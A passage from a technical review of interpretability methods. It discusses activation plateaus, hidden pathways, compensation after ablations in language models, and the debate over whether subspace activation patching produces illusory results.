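*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the effect to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each MLP is somewhat more sensitive near the boundary than elsewhere, and these differences multiply from layer to layer. Plateaus are therefore flattest when many layers separate the edit from the measurement. A late edit has fewer layers after it to flatten its effect, and measurements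 at the layer just after an edit show almost no flattening.

Plateaus can also produce false negatives. If an edit along some direction stays within the plateau, the output hardly changes, and the researcher may conclude that the direction doesn't matter when the edit was too small.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated activations of Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models in random directions and measured how fast the result changed several layers later. It changed slowly near the natural activation and fastest at around 90° of rotation. This is consistent with the 40° figure for GPT-2 small, which is the angle at which the output first begins to change noticeably.

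Finlayson and colleagues also made synthetic activations with the mean and covariance of natural ones. At many layers, the synthetic activations shrank from one layer to the next, while natural activations grew. After more layers, the synthetic activations' growth rate approached the natural rate, which the researchers interpreted as error correction that moves activations towards more natural regions. If so, an edit's unnaturalness may be much harder to detect a few layers later. But the edited activation may return to a natural region that corresponds to a different meaning. Growth rate is a single number, so it can't rule this out.

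An activation can evidently resemble natural ones in some statistical respects without having a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE latents, with realistic statistical and geometric properties, had no plateaus like those around activations from real text.

Whether a disturbance does harm also depends on what the model is asked. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes experiments that either added noise to the activations of one of two sentences or set random entries to zero. At a range of strengths, the models could still answer simple comprehension questions and could also identify the disturbed sentence. The disturbance therefore left a trace in the activations that could affect an answer, even though it would have seemed harmless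 if judged only by the comprehension questions.

### Random directions and chosen ones

Most of these experiments used random directions, and the results can depend on how those directions are drawn. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by distances of up to 101, where two natural activations are about 82 apart on average. As the distance grew, the output typically changed little at first and then more steadily. Directions drawn uniformly had less effect than directions drawn with the covariance of natural activations, so uniform noise overstates a model's robustness to more realistic perturbations.

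Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the earlier comparison by Heimersheim and Mendel, which had suggested that moving towards another natural activation disturbs GPT-2 sooner than moving in a random direction. Moving towards another activation also removes part of the original, and this removal accounted for much of the effect. When Lee and Heimersheim instead moved along the difference between two unrelated activations, natural and covariance-matched random directions had nearly the same effect.

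Meaningful directions do seem special in a subtler way. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) edited layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and five other models and measured the response near the end of the network. Some directions came from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For single directions and for mixtures of two, they recorded the *plateau-breaking angle*, at which the response crosses a threshold set relative to its maximum. They fitted the angles with an exponent p. If p = 2, then after adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger angle.

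In Gemma, p averaged 2.42 for contrastive directions and about 2.03 for both random directions and the main directions of natural variation (found by PCA). The difference is consistent but modest. If two directions are equally sensitive and p = 2.4, the formula implies that an even mixture must move the activation only about 6% further sideways than either direction alone to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the difference as evidence of error correction that favours the model's features, but acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as a mechanism that returns activations to the manifold after small disturbances.

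The individual directions differed far more in sensitivity. The most responsive direction changed the next-token probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive. Rotations of 20° to 30° along contrastive directions were enough to change the subject of the generated text, for example by making a stranger in the story poor.

A network's high tolerance of random edits is little evidence that it will tolerate an edit whose direction an optimiser has chosen. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per activation, so typically only about 1/√768, or 1/28, of a random edit's length lies along any particular direction. Suppose the output changes once the activation has moved by 2 along one sensitive direction. A random edit would typically need a length of about 55 to change the output, but an edit along the sensitive direction needs only 2. Thousands of random trials could miss that direction,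 while an optimiser that follows the gradient may find it quickly.

A method called MELBO searches for directions that cause the largest change in later layers, and researchers have found that some of them steer the model in interpretable ways. A strong response to an optimised direction therefore does not prove that the direction is unnatural. DAS instead searches for edits that produce the output a hypothesis predicts, and its objective does not require those edits to stay where the network is known to tolerate them.

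## How an edit can switch on a dormant circuit

An edit that leaves the region a network tolerates can still produce exactly the answer the researcher predicted, by activating a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Grant and colleagues call such a part a *hidden pathway*, which they define as any unit, direction in activation space or subcircuit that is inactive on the natural activations for a given context, but becomes active and affects the output under an edit. Because the definition depends on context, the same part can be a hidden pathway on one dataset and active on the natural activations for another.

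### A circuit with a silent unit

Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The circuit takes an activation of four numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), and passes it to three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score s is the sum of the three. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations, labelled A1 and A2 for class A and B1 and B2 for class B below.

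Suppose a researcher wants to turn class B activations into class A ones by adding the difference between the class means. The average of A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the average of B1 and B2 is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector to add is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
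| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the output as intended both times. But on the edited B1, the two units that identify class A on natural activations stay at zero. The whole score comes from u₃, which is zero on all four natural activations. A researcher who used this result to explain how the circuit normally recognises class A would be describing a mechanism that the circuit does not use on natural activations.

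On the edited B2, the same vector works through u₁, which has the same value as on A1. This looks more like the natural mechanism, but the inputs to the unit differ. On A1, h₁ supplies all of the 0.75 weighted sum. On the edited B2, h₁ supplies 0.375, h₂ supplies 0.125 and h₄ supplies 0.25. Both natural class A activations have h₄ = 0, so the h₄ contribution is left over from class B. Without it, the weighted sum would equal the unit's threshold and the unit would output nothing. The edit activates no silent unit here, but its effect still depends on a combination of hidden values that never occurs in class A.

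The two cases differ in which thresholds the edit crosses, not in its distance from the natural activations. Both edited activations are √0.75 ≈ 0.87 from both A1 and A2. In this circuit u₃ is very easy to activate because its weighted sum is zero on A1 and A2, so any push in the right direction takes it over the threshold. A silent unit whose weighted sum was further below the threshold would need a larger edit.

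### Projecting the edit back onto class A

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the edited activation onto the convex hull of class A, which contains every weighted average of the natural class A activations. They report that after this projection, u₃ no longer activates and the network no longer classifies the result as class A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence and not from a mechanism within the natural region.

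The arithmetic supports the weaker conclusion that the circuit fails at only one point in the hull of A1 and A2. The hull is the line segment of points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with t between 0 and 1, and u₃ is zero everywhere on it. The score is 0.5t − 0.25 for t above 0.5, 0.5 − t for t below 0.5, and zero at t = 0.5. So the circuit assigns every point on the segment to class A except the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the class average. The midpoint happens to be the closest point in the hull to both edited activations, so both projections land on it.

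The edited B2 therefore fails the check too, although u₃ was never active there. An edit that produced exactly the average class A activation would also fail. If the projection had been slightly to one side, at (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), the score would have been 0.05 and the check would have passed. The hidden pathway in B1 is real, but the evidence for it is the value of u₃, not the failed projection.

The convex hull is also larger than the natural distribution. Here the natural distribution of class A is two points, and the hull also includes every point between them. A nonlinear network does not necessarily treat a mixture of two class A activations as class A.

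### The right answer until the context changes

A hidden pathway can also change the network's behaviour in situations the researcher never tested. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with an output layer that computes three scores:

- Class A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- Class B: 0.25
- Class C: u₃ + v − 1

The output is the letter with the highest score, or the earlier letter if there is a tie. The number v comes from the context. In a language model, it might represent information from other positions in the text.

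For the edited B1, where u₃ = 0.5, classes A and B tie at 0.25 and class C scores v − 0.5. The circuit outputs A, as the researcher intended, when v is at most 0.75, and C when v is higher.

Grant and colleagues compare this with natural activations only by noting that these never give class C when v is below 1. The matrices give a higher threshold. For A1, B1 and B2, class C scores v − 1 and must exceed 0.25 to win, so v must exceed 1.25. For A2, the score must exceed 0.5, so v must exceed 1.5. The edited activation thus gives an answer that no natural activation would give when v is between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as the 0.75 to 1 that the paper describes. The same edit doesn't have this defect when it starts from B2, because the edited B2 has the same unit values as A1 and so keeps the natural threshold of 1.25.

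Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*, meaning a change to an activation that lies in the behavioural null space for some contexts but not all. In the example, the change is the difference between the edited B1 and a natural class A activation such as A1. Both activations give the same answer in every context with v up to 0.75, so an experiment limited to those contexts could report perfect accuracy.

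This defect matters even if the aim is only to control the output. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that testing every context is infeasible. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and check whether an edit's result depends on the context.

### Signals that normally cancel

A hidden pathway need not contain a silent unit. Grant and colleagues describe *balanced subspaces*, parts of an activation that vary from input to input but whose effects on the output always cancel. In their example, the output is the sign of

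y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input. Only h₃ and h₄ then determine the output. Take a target activation (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and a source activation (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1.

This matches the source's score exactly, but only because the patch breaks the cancellation between h₁ and h₂, so it doesn't show that h₂ carries the whole answer. Copying h₁ alone moves y further from the source's score, to 3. Copying h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1, while copying h₃ and h₄ together gives −1 with the cancellation intact. Both h₁ and h₂ are active on natural inputs, but their difference is always zero, so the dormant pathway is the direction (1, −1, 0, 0).

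Grant and colleagues doubt that balanced subspaces occur in practical models. If a weight matrix produces h from an earlier activation x, two entries of h can stay proportional for every possible x only if the corresponding rows of the matrix are proportional, and training is unlikely to produce that. They allow for an exception when x varies in only a few directions, because the rows then need to be proportional only along those directions. This exception may matter in practice, since researchers often use narrow datasets built from a few templates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) traces a related illusion to a dormant parallel pathway. There too, a patch can separate two subspaces whose effects normally cancel.

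### Heads that compensate for an ablation

Trained language models do contain parts that contribute little until an edit changes their input. Most of the evidence comes from ablations.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The model normally favours the correct name by an average logit difference of 3.56, and three name mover heads do most of the copying. The researchers ablated all three heads at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name should come next. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

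Wang and colleagues then searched the ablated network for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the output, and named the top eight *backup name movers*. On unedited runs, four of the eight closely resembled ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two mainly copied the wrong name. They guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

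The backup heads made it hard to tell whether the proposed circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the two. The difference was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when a search algorithm chose heads to make it large. The full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, therefore does not predict how the model behaves under every ablation.

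In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of the compensation by ablating the name movers and measuring how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. Two "negative" heads accounted for 39% of the total. On ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a word that already appeared in the context, the better understood of these heads lowers that word's score. In the indirect-object task, it therefore partly suppresses the correct name. When the name movers stop promoting that name, the negative heads suppress it less.

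The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so after the ablation they attend to it more and copy it themselves. Of the two mechanisms, only this one resembles a hidden pathway, because the negative heads are already active on natural inputs and the ablation makes them do less.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the top token's logit without passing through later layers. They also replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded how far the logit fell.

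In most layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would have done, even though it also deprived later layers of input they use. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the leading token, a behaviour called *erasure*, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

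In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At some depths, the compensation also closely tracked the size of the direct effect, which explained 92% of the variance in compensation for attention layer 23 of 32. Nearly all of the compensation for that layer came from the MLPs. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

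McGrath and colleagues illustrate both responses with a toy model whose output is y = x + f, where x equals some input u on every natural run. In the erasure version, f = −x, so y is always zero. In the self-repair version, f is zero when x = u and equals u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both versions, at zero in the first and u in the second. In the self-repair version, f meets the definition of a hidden pathway because it is zero on every natural run and becomes active only under the edit.

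### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether compensation also occurs outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using up to a million tokens per model from The Pile, a large training dataset. Self-repair is the part of the expected drop in the correct token's logit that doesn't occur. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

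Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, to avoid measuring mostly noise. Many heads in the later layers of models from several families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

Part of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. The final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so everything else is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2%. The new logit is 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead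 of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output in response.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the LayerNorm divisor shrank on about 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to compute it.

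Individual MLP neurons account for another part of the compensation, mostly by erasing less. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

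Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. The LayerNorm result made them more cautious, and they think many apparent repairs may only be side effects of taking the model off its natural distribution. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda's results also count against treating all compensation as an artefact. On more general text, the backup heads of the indirect-object task sometimes move names without any ablation, so they don't serve only as replacements for damaged heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads a copy of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal and that the earliest one normally handles it, leaving less for the later ones to do. Under this hypothesis,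 many layers successively refine a guess about the next token. The hypothesis doesn't fit every component, since induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do not seem to undergo self-repair.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

In a patching experiment, the researcher usually predicts a specific new output. A hidden pathway can produce that output even if the hypothesis is wrong, so hidden pathways tend to cause false positives. In an ablation, the researcher predicts that the output will get worse if the component matters. Self-repair tends to cause false negatives here because it keeps the output nearly the same, which makes an important component look unimportant.

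The self-repair version of the toy model can lead to both errors. A researcher who sets x to zero and sees no change may conclude that x is irrelevant, although x supplies the entire output on every natural run. Another researcher may see f supplying the output in the ablated network and conclude that f is the network's normal mechanism. A similar mistake could happen with the backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues identified by their influence after the ablation. Wang and colleagues avoided it by also examining these heads in unedited runs, and they warn that ablating some components reveals different structure in the model.

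In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, patching a name mover had much less effect in the clean run than in the corrupted one. Compensation may also explain this difference, because in the clean run the other heads still receive the information that lets them compensate.

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair does limited harm when researchers only want to find which components belong to a circuit. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their effects. The 5% drop after ablating all the name movers shows that this defence can fail on a narrow task. Researchers may also include or exclude borderline components by mistake if the amount of repair differs between components. McGrath and colleagues warn more broadly against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it does little, and note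 that the network is more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components.

Measuring direct effects in the unedited run can reveal components that an ablation misses, but it can also overstate how much the output depends on a component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating it changes the logit by only 0.3, which is the correct measure of how much the output would change without the head. Ablation also measures that change correctly when there is a backup head, but the result gives little evidence about which head produces the effect in the unedited run.

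## The subspace patching illusion and the dispute over it

Training builds backup heads into the network. A patch can also activate a dormant pathway through a component that plays no part in the task, if the researcher can choose which direction of the activation to replace. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues explained how this happens and called it an interpretability illusion. In January 2024, a group that included the developers of DAS reproduced the main measurements but rejected the word "illusion".

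### Building the misleading direction

To patch a single direction, a researcher picks a unit vector v, measures how far each activation extends along it, and gives the target the source's value:

ĥ = h_target + (p_source − p_target) v, where p = v·h

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. The patch can only have the intended effect if the two runs differ along v and if moving along v changes the output. When v is a direction the network uses, both conditions hold for the same reason. But v can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions:

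- A *disconnected* direction d differs between the two inputs, but no later computation depends on it.
- A *dormant* direction m can change the output, but has the same value on both inputs.

Patching d or m alone does not change the output, because d does not affect the later layers and the target already has the value copied along m. The illusion arises when v is their normalised sum, (d + m)/√2.

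Suppose the source exceeds the target by δ along d. The difference along v is then δ/√2, and the patch adds

(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) d + (δ/2) m

So a difference of 2 along the disconnected direction d moves the activation by 1 along the dormant direction m, and only the movement along m affects the output.

Patching along a mixture at angle α, v = d cos α + m sin α, moves the activation by δ cos α sin α along m. This movement is largest at 45°, where d and m have equal weight, so a search for the strongest patch should end up near an even mixture. Patching d and m together as a two-dimensional subspace instead gives each direction its own source value, and the effect disappears.

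### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input. The hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x) and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows the results for a target input of 1 and a source input of 5. The last column gives the distance to the line of natural activations, (x, 0, x).

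| Activation | h | From h₂ | From h₃ | y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | (5, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Target, patched along h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.83 |
| Target, patched along the sum of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.45 |

Both patches give the output 5 and move the hidden state off the natural line, though the misleading patch lands closer to the line than the patch along h₃. After the patch along h₃, that unit produces the whole output, as it does on natural inputs. The misleading patch leaves h₃ at its old value, and four-fifths of the output comes from a unit that is otherwise always zero.

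A smaller edit still moves the activation off the manifold. With a source input of 1.1, the patched activation is (1.05, 0.05, 1), only 0.07 from where it started. But h₂ is always zero in the unedited network, so any other value lies outside the natural distribution. In a trained network, a dormant direction usually varies a little, so how far an edit takes the activation off the manifold depends on the edit's size relative to that variation.

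### Why an MLP offers so many such pairs

In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix W_out maps their values to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The null space of W_out therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the hidden layer's total. Every direction in it is disconnected, because the hidden units affect the rest of the network only through W_out.

Suppose an early component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one uses it, while an MLP between them contributes nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that this MLP will probably contain both ingredients of the illusion.

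The dormant direction exists because the MLP's output matrix, W_out, has full rank. For any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later component depends on, some combination of hidden units writes to it. If the MLP takes no part in the task, its natural activations should vary little along that combination.

The disconnected direction exists because the MLP's input already contains the feature, and the hidden units reflect much of that input whether or not their response serves any purpose. The nonlinearity could destroy this information, so Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on web text and compared the geometry of the activations before the nonlinearity with the geometry of the part after it that lies in the null space of W_out, and so is discarded. A linear fit explained about 80% or more of the variance in every layer except the first. Two classes of input that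 are easy to separate before the nonlinearity should therefore stay roughly separable in the discarded part.

Both conditions can hold even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task. The argument gives a reason to expect misleading directions in many layers, but no estimate of how often an ordinary experiment will select one.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

The main experiment again uses the indirect-object task (IOI), this time to find the signal that represents name order. In "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name comes second in the first sentence. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position to the residual stream for the name movers in layers 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

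Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden layer that would make the model act as if the names were in the source prompt's order. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. In every test, they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model choose the repeated name. They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8.

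The first column of results shows the percentage by which the patch lowered the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name. At 100% the two logits are equal, and above 100% the repeated name has the higher logit. The second column shows how often the model's prediction changed to the repeated name.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
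| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its component outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its component in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its component that the name movers use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its remaining component | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, but replacing just one direction within it removed nearly half of its preference for that answer.

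Two tests link this result to the construction. Removing the null-space component, which cannot affect the output by itself, cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. When Makelov and colleagues projected natural activations onto each component, the null-space component separated the two name orders much more clearly than the component that W_out passes on. The components had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mixture that the theory predicts.

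Without the patch, the MLP's output barely differed between the two name orders along the direction that steers the name movers' attention. The patch made this difference large and reversed its sign.

A single direction might have been too narrow to capture what the MLP represents, so the researchers repeated the search with a 100-dimensional subspace. Patching this subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%. When they split each of the 100 directions into its two components and patched all 200, the reduction fell to 17%, so the larger subspace depended on the same coupling.

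In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues added an MLP with random weights alongside the real one. They trained a direction in the random MLP's hidden layer, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the direction found in the trained MLP. Random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so a strong patching effect at this location is poor evidence that the trained MLP has learned anything about them.

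The residual-stream direction did much better on the same tests. Every part of the residual stream after layer 8 affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that affect where the three main name movers attend. About 91% of the learned direction's length lay within these dimensions, compared with half for a random direction. Most of the effect remained when they removed the part of the direction outside them. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different values along the learned direction for the two name orders.

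Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because a signal can bypass an MLP but must pass through the stream. They claim only that the illusion is less likely there. Even in this success case, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The DAS training objective encourages this excess.

### Factual recall and edits to weights

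In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tried to change facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly, covering eight relations. For each pair, they trained a DAS direction in an MLP's hidden layer at the last token of the subject, so that patching along it would replace one fact's answer with the other's. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" was meant to produce "Rome".

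The learned directions often succeeded. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space component, and replacing the whole hidden layer had a negligible effect. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space component and about 0.4 with the other component. As in the IOI experiment, most of the variation came from the component that W_out discards.

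These patches are closely related to ROME (Meng et al., 2022), a method that permanently changes a fact in a model by adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ to W_out. For a hidden activation u, the edit adds (b·u)a to the MLP's output, so the change is always along a, by an amount that depends on u.

Patching a direction v from a source activation u_s into a target u_t changes the MLP's output by

((u_s − u_t)·v) W_out v

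If a is this vector and b satisfies b·u_t = 1, the weight edit has exactly the same effect on the target token as the patch. Many vectors b satisfy this condition, and ROME's formula gives the one that should disturb other activations least. Unlike the patch, the weight edit also affects every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions about the facts.

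They also did the reverse, approximating real ROME edits with interventions on a single direction of the hidden layer. The edits and their approximations were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When the researchers removed the null-space component from the approximation, its success at inserting the new fact fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty.

This offers an explanation for why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. If the edit can work through a dormant direction, its success is little evidence of where the model stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues do not object to editing a fact through a dormant pathway, only to concluding that the edited layer is where the model stores it.

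### The objection from geometry

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these results as discoveries about distributed representations. They mainly object that natural activations vary in whatever directions the earlier weights produce, and this variation can extend into the null space of the later weights. A direction that the network uses may therefore have a component in the null space, and a test that removes that component could reject the direction.

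They try to show this with the three-unit network. The direction of h₃, the unit that carries the signal, is (0, 0, 1), and its component outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify the correct direction as illusory.

The calculation depends on leaving the vector at its length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a unit vector. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger, but it restores the full effect, and the output becomes 5. Because the network has only one output, removing the null-space component from any vector leaves a vector on the same line, through (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't identify the illusion in this network. It is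 more informative in GPT-2, where W_out passes on 768 dimensions.

The geometric point still limits what the test can show. With a unit vector, a drop means that the null-space component accounts for a larger share of the difference between the two inputs than of the direction itself. That could be true to some extent of a direction the network uses. The IOI result is convincing mainly because the drop is large and replacing the whole MLP has the opposite effect.

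Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions stay within the region of natural activations by construction. But patching only part of an activation can move it outside that region, as both patches in the three-unit network do.

### Whether cancelling signals count

The reply also describes the hidden layer in different coordinates, using the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂ instead of h₁ and h₂ themselves. On natural inputs, the sum contributes x to the output and the difference contributes −x, so the network computes x − x + x. In these coordinates, the supposedly illusory direction carries a copy of the input, just as h₃ does. Wu and colleagues argue that several causal descriptions therefore fit this network equally well.

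Makelov and colleagues had made much the same observation about their example, and they describe the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" as artificial there. In *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching* (2023), the blog post that preceded the paper, they concede that calling the effect an illusion may be a judgment call. They think the case for an illusion is stronger in a transformer, because the equivalent change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. They therefore assume that components such as MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units of explanation. They defend this by noting that the two seem to do different kinds of work, with attention heads dominating in tasks like IOI and MLPs in recalling facts.

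They also consider it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals about the feature that happen to cancel. The experiment with random weights supports them. If a random MLP inserted at the same point has an equally strong direction, then almost any layer there would count as representing name order, and we learn little about the trained layer by saying that it does. Wu and colleagues could correctly reply that even random weights carry the information forward, but on natural inputs the later layers would receive none of it from the pair of directions that cancel.

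### Metrics, correlations and overfitting

The other objections concern the quality of the evidence. Wu and colleagues judge DAS by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and by that measure the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions. They contrast this with values of around 85% in their own work on a larger model and interpret it as a failure to find any relevant structure, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled.

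They also argue that a percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. But GPT-2 small is rarely so undecided on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the name-order signal, so no single component should be expected to reverse the prediction. Three components as strong as this direction would together reverse it.

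Wu and colleagues are also wary of drawing conclusions from how activations are distributed, since an activation can correlate strongly with a concept but have little causal effect. This warning is fair in general, but the illusion depends on this kind of correlation, and Makelov and colleagues tested for it with interventions as well as projections.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and evaluated on the same single pair of facts. This test could support only the hypothesis that the model returns the source prompt's answer, which would be true of any patch that works. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could pass such a test but few would generalise to other facts. The experiment therefore shows that a dormant pathway can change the model's factual answer, but not that DAS would find such a pathway when trained on varied examples.

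The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it used held-out names and an unseen template. When Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on a dataset with only two names, the directions it found did much better on the training data than on the full test set. These directions were still weak in layers far from where the model transmits the signal, so overfitting alone did not create a strong direction in every layer tested. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless write in the conference version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

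### What the two groups still disagree about

Wu and colleagues ran their own IOI experiments with DAS in GPT-2 small and got results close to the earlier ones. At the last token, a single direction achieved an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 4% in the MLP's hidden layer, and 0% at the MLP's input and output.

Wu and colleagues traced the signal to layer 8's attention. IIA was about 11% before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention block and 69% after the whole layer. No single head gave an IIA above zero. Leaving out head 6 or head 10, both identified earlier by Wang and colleagues, lowered IIA the most, but the two heads together gave an IIA of less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads.

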